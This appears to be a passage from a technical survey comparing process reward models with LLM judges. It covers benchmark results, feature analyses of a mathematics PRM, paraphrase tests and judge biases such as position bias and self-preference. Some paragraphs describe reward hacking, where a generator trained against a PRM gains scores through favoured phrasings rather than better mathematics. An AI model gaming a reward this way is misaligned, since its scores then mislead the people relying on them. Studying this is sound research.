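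Among models of similar size, however, the trained scorer won easily. The PRM with human labels started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 19.9 when prompted as a judge. Training on step labels raised that to 56.5. The judges that beat this PRM were much larger or were reasoning models, and they also had more computing time for each verdict. For the open models, the table gives the result of voting over eight verdicts. With a single verdict per solution, QwQ's average falls from 71.5 to 49.1 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 61.2 to 58.5. (Some of QwQ's drop may come from a change in how it generated text, since the single verdicts always used the likeliest next token.)

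The results support the claim that being general-purpose helps a model judge solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is specialized for mathematics, averaged 45.5 when judging mathematics, almost 16 points below the general-purpose model of the same size. It accepted nearly every sound solution but missed more errors than the general-purpose model did.

Newer versions of a model were usually better judges too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 29.1 in version 3, 52.7 in version 3.1 and 58.0 in version 3.3, all released in 2024. But the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.1 to 5.1 between versions 3 and 3.1.

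All these models are now old. Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.3 before they trained it, almost as high as GPT-4o had. PRMs don't improve as steadily as general-purpose models. In a comparison of PRMs in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025, was still the strongest overall, although the newer method beat it on the MATH portion.

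Comparisons of new reward models with old judges can therefore be misleading. *GPRM* repeats the 2024 scores for GPT-4o and o1-mini, so beating those scores wouldn't show that a PRM is better than a current judge. Testing a current judge on ProcessBench might not show which is better either, because o1-mini's score already left little room for improvement and newer models may have seen the published cases in training.

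### Judges with and without training

Generative reward models write out their reasoning as judges do, but they have been trained for the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, fine-tuned reasoning models on 23,000 examples of checking solutions to MATH problems. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program and reads the output before giving its verdict. When it did this several times and averaged the scores, a version with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench, and one with 7 billion beat a 72-billion-parameter discriminative PRM.

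This success isn't evidence that an untrained judge would do as well. It may even weaken the case for untrained judges, because it shows how much a small model gains from a modest amount of training. The same is true of ThinkPRM and of Lee and colleagues' generative ORM.

The word "judge" can refer to both trained evaluators and general-purpose models. All ten judges on the JETTS leaderboard are language models fine-tuned to assess responses, so they are trained evaluators, not LLM judges in the sense used here. Zhou and colleagues tested only one judge without this fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, and only at choosing among finished answers.

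### Choosing among finished answers

JETTS measures how much a judge adds to a generator's accuracy. For mathematics, code and instruction following, each generator wrote ten answers per question. The table gives the average accuracy of the four general-purpose generators, in percent, on four of the eight test sets.

| Test set | Single answer | Majority voting | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | SFR-Judge 70B | Best score-only reward model |
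|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 47.2 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 51.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 42.3 | – | 41.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| IFEval (instructions, checked by software) | 80.2 | – | 78.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions, checked by GPT-4 Turbo) | 36.9 | – | 43.2 | 49.3 | 47.9 |

SFR-Judge matched or beat the best reward model on all four sets. The last column shows the best of the three reward models for each generator, which favours the reward models. But the judge also had advantages, with 70 billion parameters against their 8 to 27 billion, and 90 comparisons per question. Most of the smaller judges did worse than the best reward model.

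The reward models were also weak baselines in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues call them outcome reward models (ORMs), but they were trained on preferences between responses rather than on labels of right and wrong answers. Majority voting beat the best of them on MATH by three points. Majority voting also came within a point of SFR-Judge, and beat it when the generator was one of the two largest models.

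The biggest gains came on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges which response is better. On IFEval, where software checks whether a response followed instructions such as a word limit, SFR-Judge gained only 1.1 points and the untrained judge made results worse. The AlpacaEval gains may partly reflect preferences that language models share. Yang and colleagues warn of a similar circularity when a judge supplies the training reward and a judge from the same family evaluates the result.

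Telling the judge what to look for helped less than one would expect from the case for judges. Prompts written specifically for mathematics or code didn't close the gap between those subjects and instruction following. The judges' written criticism didn't help the generators either. When a generator used it to revise an answer, the revision never clearly beat both the original answer and the one chosen by reranking.

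### Steering unfinished work

Judges did worse at beam search, where they had to compare unfinished solutions. At each step, the judge kept five of ten candidates and the generator continued each in two ways, for up to ten steps. Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit as

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the accuracy with the judge's choices, $p_{\text{greedy}}$ is the accuracy of a single answer and $p_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy with perfect choices. A value of 0 means that the judge added nothing. Over all the mathematics and code sets, the best judge reached 0.138, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with a tenth as many parameters, reached 0.195.

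The difference was larger on MATH, where the PRM averaged 0.245 over six generators and SFR-Judge 0.078. An unfinished solution is hard to judge because its first lines may contain nothing to check, as in "Let $x$ be the number of red marbles", so the judge has to predict whether they will lead to a correct answer. Several of the ten candidates may also be nearly equivalent. PRMs learn from scores for partial solutions, whereas these judges learned mostly from complete responses.

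Zhou and colleagues tested how much the missing text mattered by having the generator complete each candidate before scoring. On MATH, this raised SFR-Judge from 0.078 to 0.219, but it also raised the PRM from 0.245 to 0.337. So incompleteness explains some, but not most, of the judge's deficit. Across the mathematics sets, completing the solutions helped seven judges and slightly hurt three, mainly weaker ones.

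The PRM didn't lead on all the programming sets. On BigCodeBench, its benefit stayed between −0.03 and 0.04 with the four general-purpose generators. Skywork-Critic, another fine-tuned judge with 70 billion parameters, had a benefit of between 0.02 and 0.08. That fits the argument that a specialised scorer loses its advantage outside its own subject, although Skywork-Critic's gains were small too.

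### What a judgement costs

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives prices for three judges alongside their accuracy. The task was to decide whether a model's criticism of an answer was sound by comparing it with the main points of a human critique:

| Judge | Price per million tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $15.00 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.00 | 85.7% |
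| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | 73.5% |

The paper chooses GPT-5 mini as the better value. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/49, so the test probably had 49 cases, and the top two judges differed on about three of them.

At these prices, a judgement that uses 1,000 tokens costs roughly 1.5 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2 cents with GPT-5 mini. Choosing among ten answers by pairwise comparison costs $1.35 per question with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18 cents with GPT-5 mini, while pointwise scoring costs 15 cents and 2 cents. Either method is affordable for an important legal question. Scoring a million answers one at a time in a training run would cost $15,000 or $2,000, whereas a discriminative reward model running at the speed Lee and colleagues measured would take less than ten minutes.

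A developer can reduce the cost by having a judge label training data for a small PRM. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations and once with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. The PRM trained on the judge's labels averaged 46.5 on ProcessBench, against 40.1 for the one trained on sampled labels. On OlympiadBench, they scored 39.4 and 19.4. But the judge averaged 61.2 on ProcessBench, so much of its ability didn't pass to the smaller model. A PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5 with less than a third as many solutions.

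### Judging law and medicine

Neither ProcessBench nor JETTS covers law or medicine, where labelled data is scarce and a judge's broad knowledge should help most. Some indirect evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' 14-subject data, which Llama-3.1-70B needed reference answers to label well. Its general knowledge wasn't enough on its own, but a current model knows more and reasons better, so it might not need that help. To find out, researchers would have to give a current judge and a trained reward model the same sampled answers to law or medical questions, without reference answers, and measure how much each gains over majority voting.

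## Whether the subject or the style of the work breaks a reward model

When a mathematics PRM does badly on law questions, it may lack the legal knowledge to spot the errors. If so, training on more subjects should help, and so should using a judge that already knows more law. But the answers may also look unlike anything in the PRM's training data, with long sentences and no equations. Researchers can test this second explanation within mathematics, because it predicts that a PRM will also fail on mathematical work written by a model with an unfamiliar style.

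### A mathematics PRM on reasoning models

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the mathematics PRMs Zeng and colleagues had tested. Seven generators attempted problems from three mathematics collections. At each step, the generator wrote five continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the search kept the one the PRM scored highest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with the PRM. The last three generators are reasoning models.

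| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
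| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

The PRM helped the ordinary mathematical models in all 12 cases, but the reasoning models did worse with it in eight of nine. Like the reasoning models, DeepSeekMath was trained with reinforcement learning, though not to deliberate at length, and the PRM improved all three of its scores. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that long deliberation causes the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

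DeepSeek-R1-Llama's 17.5-point gain on OlympiadBench is an exception to Dontsov and colleagues' claim that the PRM consistently fails to improve reasoning models, and it is larger than any ordinary model's gain on any collection. The model solved 41.5% of the problems with the PRM, but without it, even four attempts produced a correct answer on only 32%. Its scores without the PRM were surprisingly low, below those of the ordinary Qwen2.5-Math on all three collections. If a length limit cut off some of its answers, a PRM that happened to favour shorter solutions could raise accuracy without judging the mathematics any better.

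The losses are mostly small, averaging about two points, or ten problems on MATH-500. Any one of them could be chance, but eight losses out of nine probably aren't. Picking a continuation at random would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so the PRM seems to have been about as useful as random choice, or slightly worse. Qwen3 had little to gain on MATH-500, because four attempts solved only one percentage point more problems than one attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Llama lost 4.6 points there, even though it could have gained 11.

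The search procedure may be part of the problem. When asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100, Qwen3 pairs the terms, reaches −50 and then rechecks the result on several shorter sums. Splitting such writing at blank lines can produce fragments that contain a doubt or a change of plan but no mathematics to check. Length effects could also contribute, as could a PRM's penalties for errors that have been corrected. Choosing among finished answers avoids the fragments. Chen and colleagues tested a mathematics PRM that preferred solutions containing reconsideration, and it did slightly better than majority voting with the reasoning model QwQ.

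### Formatting features inside the PRM

To find out what the PRM was responding to, Dontsov and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers that each of its 28 layers computes from the text. They first fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, to predict the PRM's own score. They used 12,000 steps from each generator, fitting the probes on five sixths of them and measuring $R^2$ on the rest. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

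For ordinary models, $R^2$ started near 0 and rose only in the second half of the PRM's layers, but for reasoning models it was above 0.6 from the second layer on. Dontsov and colleagues infer that superficial features of the text determine much of the score, because a layer that early is unlikely to have computed whether a step is valid.

That inference is plausible, but a probe shows only that a layer contains enough information to predict the score. The PRM may compute the score in some other way. For example, suppose a reasoning model usually writes "Wait" after making a mistake. A PRM that checked every calculation would still give low scores around that word, and a probe on the second layer could predict those scores from the word alone.

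The second method was a sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate the many features that a layer represents with the same numbers. An encoder $E$ turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $y = E(x)$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder $D$ reconstructs the activations as $\hat{x} = D(y)$. Training in the standard version minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |y_i|$$

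The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Dontsov and colleagues used a variant that replaces the second term with a fixed limit of 60 active features out of 32,768. They trained one autoencoder per layer on 800 million tokens of text generated by an ordinary Qwen model and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can guess what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature responded to words such as "remainder", "slope" and "numerator".

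Next they looked for features in layer 15 that were more active on reasoning models' text. If $\bar{a}_f$ is the average activation of feature $f$ per token, its score is

$$\text{Score}_f = \frac{\bar{a}_f^{\text{reasoning}}}{\bar{a}_f^{\text{reasoning}} + \bar{a}_f^{\text{ordinary}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Equal activity gives 0.5, and a score above 0.7 means that the feature is at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' text. Dontsov and colleagues kept features that passed this threshold consistently across 72 pairings of generators and problem sets, then checked them on 36 further pairings. Fifty features remained. Ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical writing, and the other 40 (80%) responded to formatting such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters.

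The 80% describes these 50 features and doesn't measure how much of the PRM's score depends on formatting. Dontsov and colleagues selected the features because they differ between two kinds of text, which also differ in formatting. A PRM that graded every step perfectly would still need to process the text, and might well contain the same 40 features without them affecting its scores. The autoencoder for layer 15 also left about a quarter of the variation in the activations unexplained.

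So far the feature analysis has found only a correlate of the failure. To test whether these features cause it, researchers could set all 40 to zero while the PRM scores reasoning models' steps, and see whether it then selects better ones. As a control, they could set 40 equally active features, chosen at random, to zero. Dontsov and colleagues report no such intervention, and they acknowledge that they studied only one PRM and couldn't compare the texts directly with its training data.

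### Rewording the same solution

A simpler way to test for a causal effect of style is to change the writing and keep the mathematics. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with the same Qwen PRM and a PRM from Skywork. They had GPT-4o reword solutions from ProcessBench, for example by changing "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together", and check that the meaning had stayed the same. For comparison, they also made changes that should lower the score. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

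| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| More concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording made almost no difference to either PRM. Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning, because both PRMs missed some of the corrupted solutions. For the Qwen PRM, that conclusion seems too strong. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution exactly as fluent as before, yet the average score fell by 0.85. The Qwen PRM does seem to depend on finding a contradiction, since its score hardly changed when the question was missing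 altogether. (Tiwari and colleagues' text describes Skywork as better than Qwen at noticing an unrelated question, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in their table.)

These results weaken the idea that style alone makes the Qwen PRM fail, but they don't refute Dontsov and colleagues. The original solutions came from ordinary Qwen and Llama models, and GPT-4o's paraphrases kept their textbook style without adding false starts, doubts or repeated checks. To connect the two studies, someone would have to rewrite ordinary solutions in the style of a reasoning model, and condense reasoning models' work into ordinary solutions without correcting its mistakes.

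Another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows that wording can matter once a generator has adapted to a PRM. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM as the only reward. On the following year's problems, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the increase depended on how the model phrased its answers. The PRM in the table was the larger, 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, which may account for some of the contrast. But a single PRM can also be insensitive to ordinary paraphrases and still overrate particular phrasings that rarely occur until training rewards them.

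### Reward models trained on a weaker generator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of this problem among ordinary models in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024). They trained several reward models on solutions by a Mistral model, then used them to choose among solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The table gives the percentage accuracy for a single answer and for the best of 64. "PRM" is the version trained on the cruder sampling labels, which require only one successful continuation.

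| Generator and test set | Single answer | ORM | PRM | Entropy-regularised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 78.1 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 88.2 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The ORM raised accuracy by about ten points on both test sets with the generator used in its training. With the new generator, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on MATH-500 and not at all on GSM8K. Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 55.2% when the ORM chose among 16 solutions to 53.4% when it chose among 64. The drop is only nine problems, but accuracy had kept improving up to 64 solutions with the Mistral generator.

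The PRMs held up better, though their gains shrank too. Some of that shrinkage was unavoidable because DeepSeek already solved 88% of the GSM8K problems, which left less room for improvement. The study includes neither majority voting nor a reward model trained on this DeepSeek generator's own solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the shrinkage came from the unfamiliar solutions.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the training steps were labelled, rather than on subject knowledge or style. They labelled steps by having the Mistral model continue from each one 16 times. Suppose Mistral finishes correctly from some step in two of the 16 attempts, while a stronger model would do so in 14. A label based on the fraction of successes would give the same step 0.125 with Mistral and 0.875 with the stronger model. A reward model trained on Mistral's labels learns to reject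 an approach that the stronger model could use successfully.

Their own method makes these labels more lenient. If $p$ is the fraction of successful continuations, the label is

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

With $\eta = 2$, the value used for the Mistral data, two successes in 16 give a label of 0.29 instead of 0.125. This PRM did best with the stronger generator, but leniency can't be the whole reason. The cruder labels are even more lenient, giving two successes a label of 1, yet they did about as well as plain fractions on MATH-500 and slightly worse on GSM8K.

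Selection also helped only up to a point with a stronger generator. OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B solved 66.2% of MATH-500 unaided. Selection by a PRM trained with plain fractions on another DeepSeek model's solutions raised this to 69.3% with 16 solutions, but only to 68.3% with 64. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that more candidates gave the PRM more chances to pick a wrong answer that it overrated. The generator had not been trained against the PRM, so the over-optimisation came from selection. The effect is small, and it can occur without a change of generator. Accuracy also peaked at 16 solutions when a 1-billion-parameter reward model chose among solutions from the Mistral generator that had supplied its training data.

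### Newer generators and unseen questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). Their judges are evaluators trained to read two answers to a question, both from the same generator, and pick the correct one. The older, weaker generators solved 17% to 26% of the problems in DeepScaleR, a large collection of competition-style mathematics, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models with three training methods, once on the older generators' answers and once on the newer ones', and tested every judge on both.

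Averaging their nine pairs of judges gives the following differences in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to judges trained and tested on the older generators:

| Training data | Tested on older generators | Tested on newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| Older generators | 0 | −3.6 |
| Newer generators | −1.1 | +0.5 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points. Most of the 3.6-point drop seems to come from outdated training data rather than from newer answers being harder to judge, as they might be if stronger models make subtler mistakes, because judges trained on newer answers were on average slightly more accurate on them than on older ones. Those judges also lost less accuracy on older answers than the older judges lost on newer ones. In this study, replacing an old judge with one trained on newer answers therefore sacrifices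 little accuracy, even on older work.

Further training can repair much of the loss. Singh and colleagues took three of the judges trained on older answers and continued their training on newer ones. For two of the three, this brought accuracy on newer answers to within a point of a judge trained from scratch on those answers.

They also compared new answers to questions from the training set with new answers to unseen questions of the same kind. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by as much as 10.2 with the largest base model. This drop was larger than the one from moving to newer generators, even though the subject and generators stayed the same. A judge may have learned the correct answers to its training questions and recognised them in new solutions. Some of its apparent skill at checking may therefore be memory, so a test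 of domain shift should compare unseen questions in the new subject with unseen questions in the old one.

Singh and colleagues found similar patterns on MMLU-Pro, so the effects aren't confined to mathematics. But none of their generators writes out long deliberations as reasoning models do, and switching to a reasoning model may be a larger shift than switching from one ordinary model to the next.

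### How much of the domain failure could be generator shift

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model, a generator unfamiliar to the Qwen PRM, wrote the answers in all 14 subjects, yet the PRM helped far more in mathematics than elsewhere. The identity of the generator therefore can't explain the difference. Style still might, because Llama presumably uses fewer equations and longer sentences when it writes about law than when it writes about algebra.

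Generator shift could explain more of VersaPRM's advantage over the mathematics PRMs, because its extra training used answers by the same Llama model. That training added about 2.6 points on average outside mathematics and more in mathematics, where the subject was already familiar. Familiarity with Llama's answers could therefore account for much of the average improvement, but not all, because training on a mixture of subjects still beat training on the same amount of new mathematics data.

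Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that switching from one ordinary generator to another does limited harm. Their discriminative PRM was trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and beat majority voting by 7.3 points with that generator. With the four other generators, it beat majority voting by 6.1 points on average, ranging from 0.6 to 12.0. The comparison is rough because the room for improvement also differed between generators.

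Generator shift probably accounts for a few points at most when neither the old nor the new generator is a reasoning model, and it doesn't explain why mathematics PRMs do so much worse in law and history than in mathematics. The effect can be larger when the new generator is a reasoning model. Dontsov and colleagues' PRM mostly stopped helping in that case, even though the subject hadn't changed. An old mathematics PRM used to score a reasoning model's legal answers is likely to suffer from both the change of subject and the change of generator.

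A crossed experiment could separate the effects of subject and style. An ordinary model and a reasoning model would each write solutions to mathematics and law questions, giving four sets. Researchers would train one PRM on each set, from the same base model and with the same number of labelled steps, then test all four PRMs on unseen questions from every set. Annotators or a language model with reference answers should label the steps, because labels from sampled continuations would depend on each generator's ability.

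Let $G(a, b)$ be the gain over majority voting on test set $b$ for a PRM trained on set $a$. The cost of training on the wrong set is then

$$L(a, b) = G(b, b) - G(a, b)$$

Both effects are measured on the same test solutions, so the room for improvement is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PRM trained on the reasoning model's legal answers gains 6 points on new legal answers from that model. If the PRM trained on the ordinary model's legal answers gains 5, changing the generator lowers the gain by 1 point. If the PRM trained on the reasoning model's mathematics gains 2, changing the subject lowers it by 4. The PRM trained on the ordinary model's mathematics differs in both generator and subject. If its gain is lower by more than 5 points, the sum of the two separate drops, each change makes the other's effect worse.

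Singh and colleagues have already compared old and new generators, and with MMLU-Pro they could test each generator on different subjects as well. Two additions would show why the PRM helps less on a new subject. Researchers could rewrite the legal answers as short numbered steps, keeping every error, and they could separately give the PRM the relevant statutes and cases with each question. If the rewriting restores most of the lost gain, the problem was the style of the answers, and if the legal material does, the PRM lacked knowledge.

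## The errors general-purpose judges make

An LLM judge that replaces a mathematics PRM may know enough law to grade legal answers, but it may be less consistent than a discriminative reward model, which scores each answer separately and always gives the same answer the same score. A judge's verdict may change with the order of the answers or from one run to the next. With some labelled examples, a developer can also work out how often an answer that a discriminative model scored 0.8 is right, but a judge's scores may not allow this. A judge's errors can be hard to notice because a wrong verdict may come with a fluent explanation.

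### Position, length and style

A judge comparing two answers usually gives its verdict as a single letter, such as "A" or "B". A slight bias toward one letter can decide a close case, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs that people have compared. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from half by only 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, choosing one position about 69% of the time.

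The direction of position bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second position when comparing summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), but the first position won on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). A correction measured on one task may therefore make judgements on another worse. Showing each pair in both orders, as Zhou and colleagues did, is safer, but it leaves a pair undecided when the verdict changes with the order. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order for 16 judges, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

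Length could mislead a judge because complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. This is surprisingly low, since even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if the better answers are often longer. They warn that the result comes from a single prompt and a single measure of length. Medical answers may be different. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment in which long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions. Comparing answers of similar length removes this cue but also rules out many comparisons.

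A confident, precise style may be harder to control for. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had judges grade answers about experimental perovskite solar cells. One of the six systems that wrote the answers could query a database of device measurements. Without an answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, but only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers. Han and colleagues think errors in statements computed from a database are hard to spot. The database system's wrong answers may also have been closer to the truth, so style might not explain the whole difference. When the judge could read the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the database system's wrong answers. It detected, for example, that one query had computed a mean when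 the question required a median.

### A model's own answers

Language models' own text is predictable to them, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it. This would explain a model's preference for its own answers even if it does not recognise them as its own.

Ansari and colleagues tested for this preference with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best, the bias of judge $j$ on a question is

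$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

The average gap was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The preference appeared with and without a grading rubric, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only about 0.09 places. The gap is slightly larger than the number of places a judge promotes its own answer. If every judge moves its own answer up by $d$ places, it pushes each of the other seven down by $d/7$ on average, so the measured gap is $8d/7$. A gap of 1.22 corresponds to a promotion of about 1.07 places.

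These rankings don't include a doctor's opinion, so they can't show whether the judges were wrong to prefer their own answers. A weak judge that ranks almost at random would also rank its own poor answers higher than the other judges did.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers comes from being unable to tell which answer is right. Suppose a judge answers a question wrongly, then prefers its own answer to a correct one 40% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer to the correct one 35% of the time, only five of the 40 points come from authorship. Across their experiments, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

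The self-preference that remained grew with model size in Qwen2.5. On AlpacaEval, it was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version, 9.2 for the 14-billion version and 11.9 for the 32-billion version. Asking judges to reason before voting did little to reduce it. The judges tested were mostly older models, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied in an experiment with ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Self-preference therefore seems real in some judges but smaller than raw comparisons suggest.

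Self-preference matters less for best-of-N than for comparing different models, because all the best-of-N candidates come from the same generator. When candidates come from several models, using a judge from another company only partly fixes the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges' scores favour models whose mistakes resemble the judge's own.

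### Repeated runs and uneven scales

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a judge can reach different verdicts on the same answer. Norman and colleagues turned this randomness off and still found some variation. The average reliability across repeated runs, where 1 means that a judge always gives the same verdict, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not stable bias. Qwen 3 8B had nearly perfect reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

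Judges also use the same scale differently. In *Self- and Other-Labels*, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, so their ratings do little to separate good answers from mediocre ones. Mistral Large 3 gave other models' work 6.02 on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 3.50, so a threshold chosen for one judge probably won't suit another.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges often gave several answers the same top mark. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges applying written criteria tended to rate work lower than human raters did, perhaps because they were reluctant to award the top levels. Judges can also be led to accept answers with no substance.

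A developer could correct for a judge's leniency or severity if the judge's confidence were well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. Norman and colleagues couldn't measure calibration because most providers don't reveal the probabilities a judge assigns to the words it outputs. A generative reward model uses those probabilities for its score, so a developer who switches to a commercial judge may lose access to them. The developer can instead repeat the judgement and count the votes, but a judge that gives the same verdict nearly every time will look certain even when it's wrong.

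### Judging without a reference answer

A judge that grades well with a reference answer may do far worse without one. Zeng and colleagues repeated their 30-question check of VersaPRM's step labels with a shorter labelling prompt that left out both the reference answer and the definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. Agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions originally labelled correct, and from 70% to 62% on those labelled faulty.

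The shorter prompt left out both the reference answer and the definitions, so the effect of the reference answer alone is unknown. The sample was also small, since 83% and 7% are about 25 and two solutions out of 30. A model that faulted every solution in the first group would have agreed with the researchers on the five or so they considered faulty, or 17%. Agreement of only 7% means the model faulted nearly all the sound solutions. The missing definitions could explain this severity just as well as the missing answer could, because without them the model wasn't told how serious a flaw had to be to count.

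Han and colleagues' solar-cell experiment is a cleaner test. It has 755 questions, such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of cell, and a program computed every correct answer from 45,441 device records. Each of the six systems answered every question, which gave 4,530 answers to grade. The judges graded them with the correct answer, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither. (The first condition also included a rule for how close a number had to be, but that rule is of little use without the number.)

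Only 20.4% of the answers were right, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the key 79.6% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same share of answers at random. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged without the key, it accepted 23.0% of answers and agreed with the key on 84.9%. Chance agreement is then $0.230 \times 0.204 + 0.770 \times 0.796$, or about 0.66, so $\kappa$ is about 0.56.

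| Judge | Material supplied | $\kappa$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
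| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
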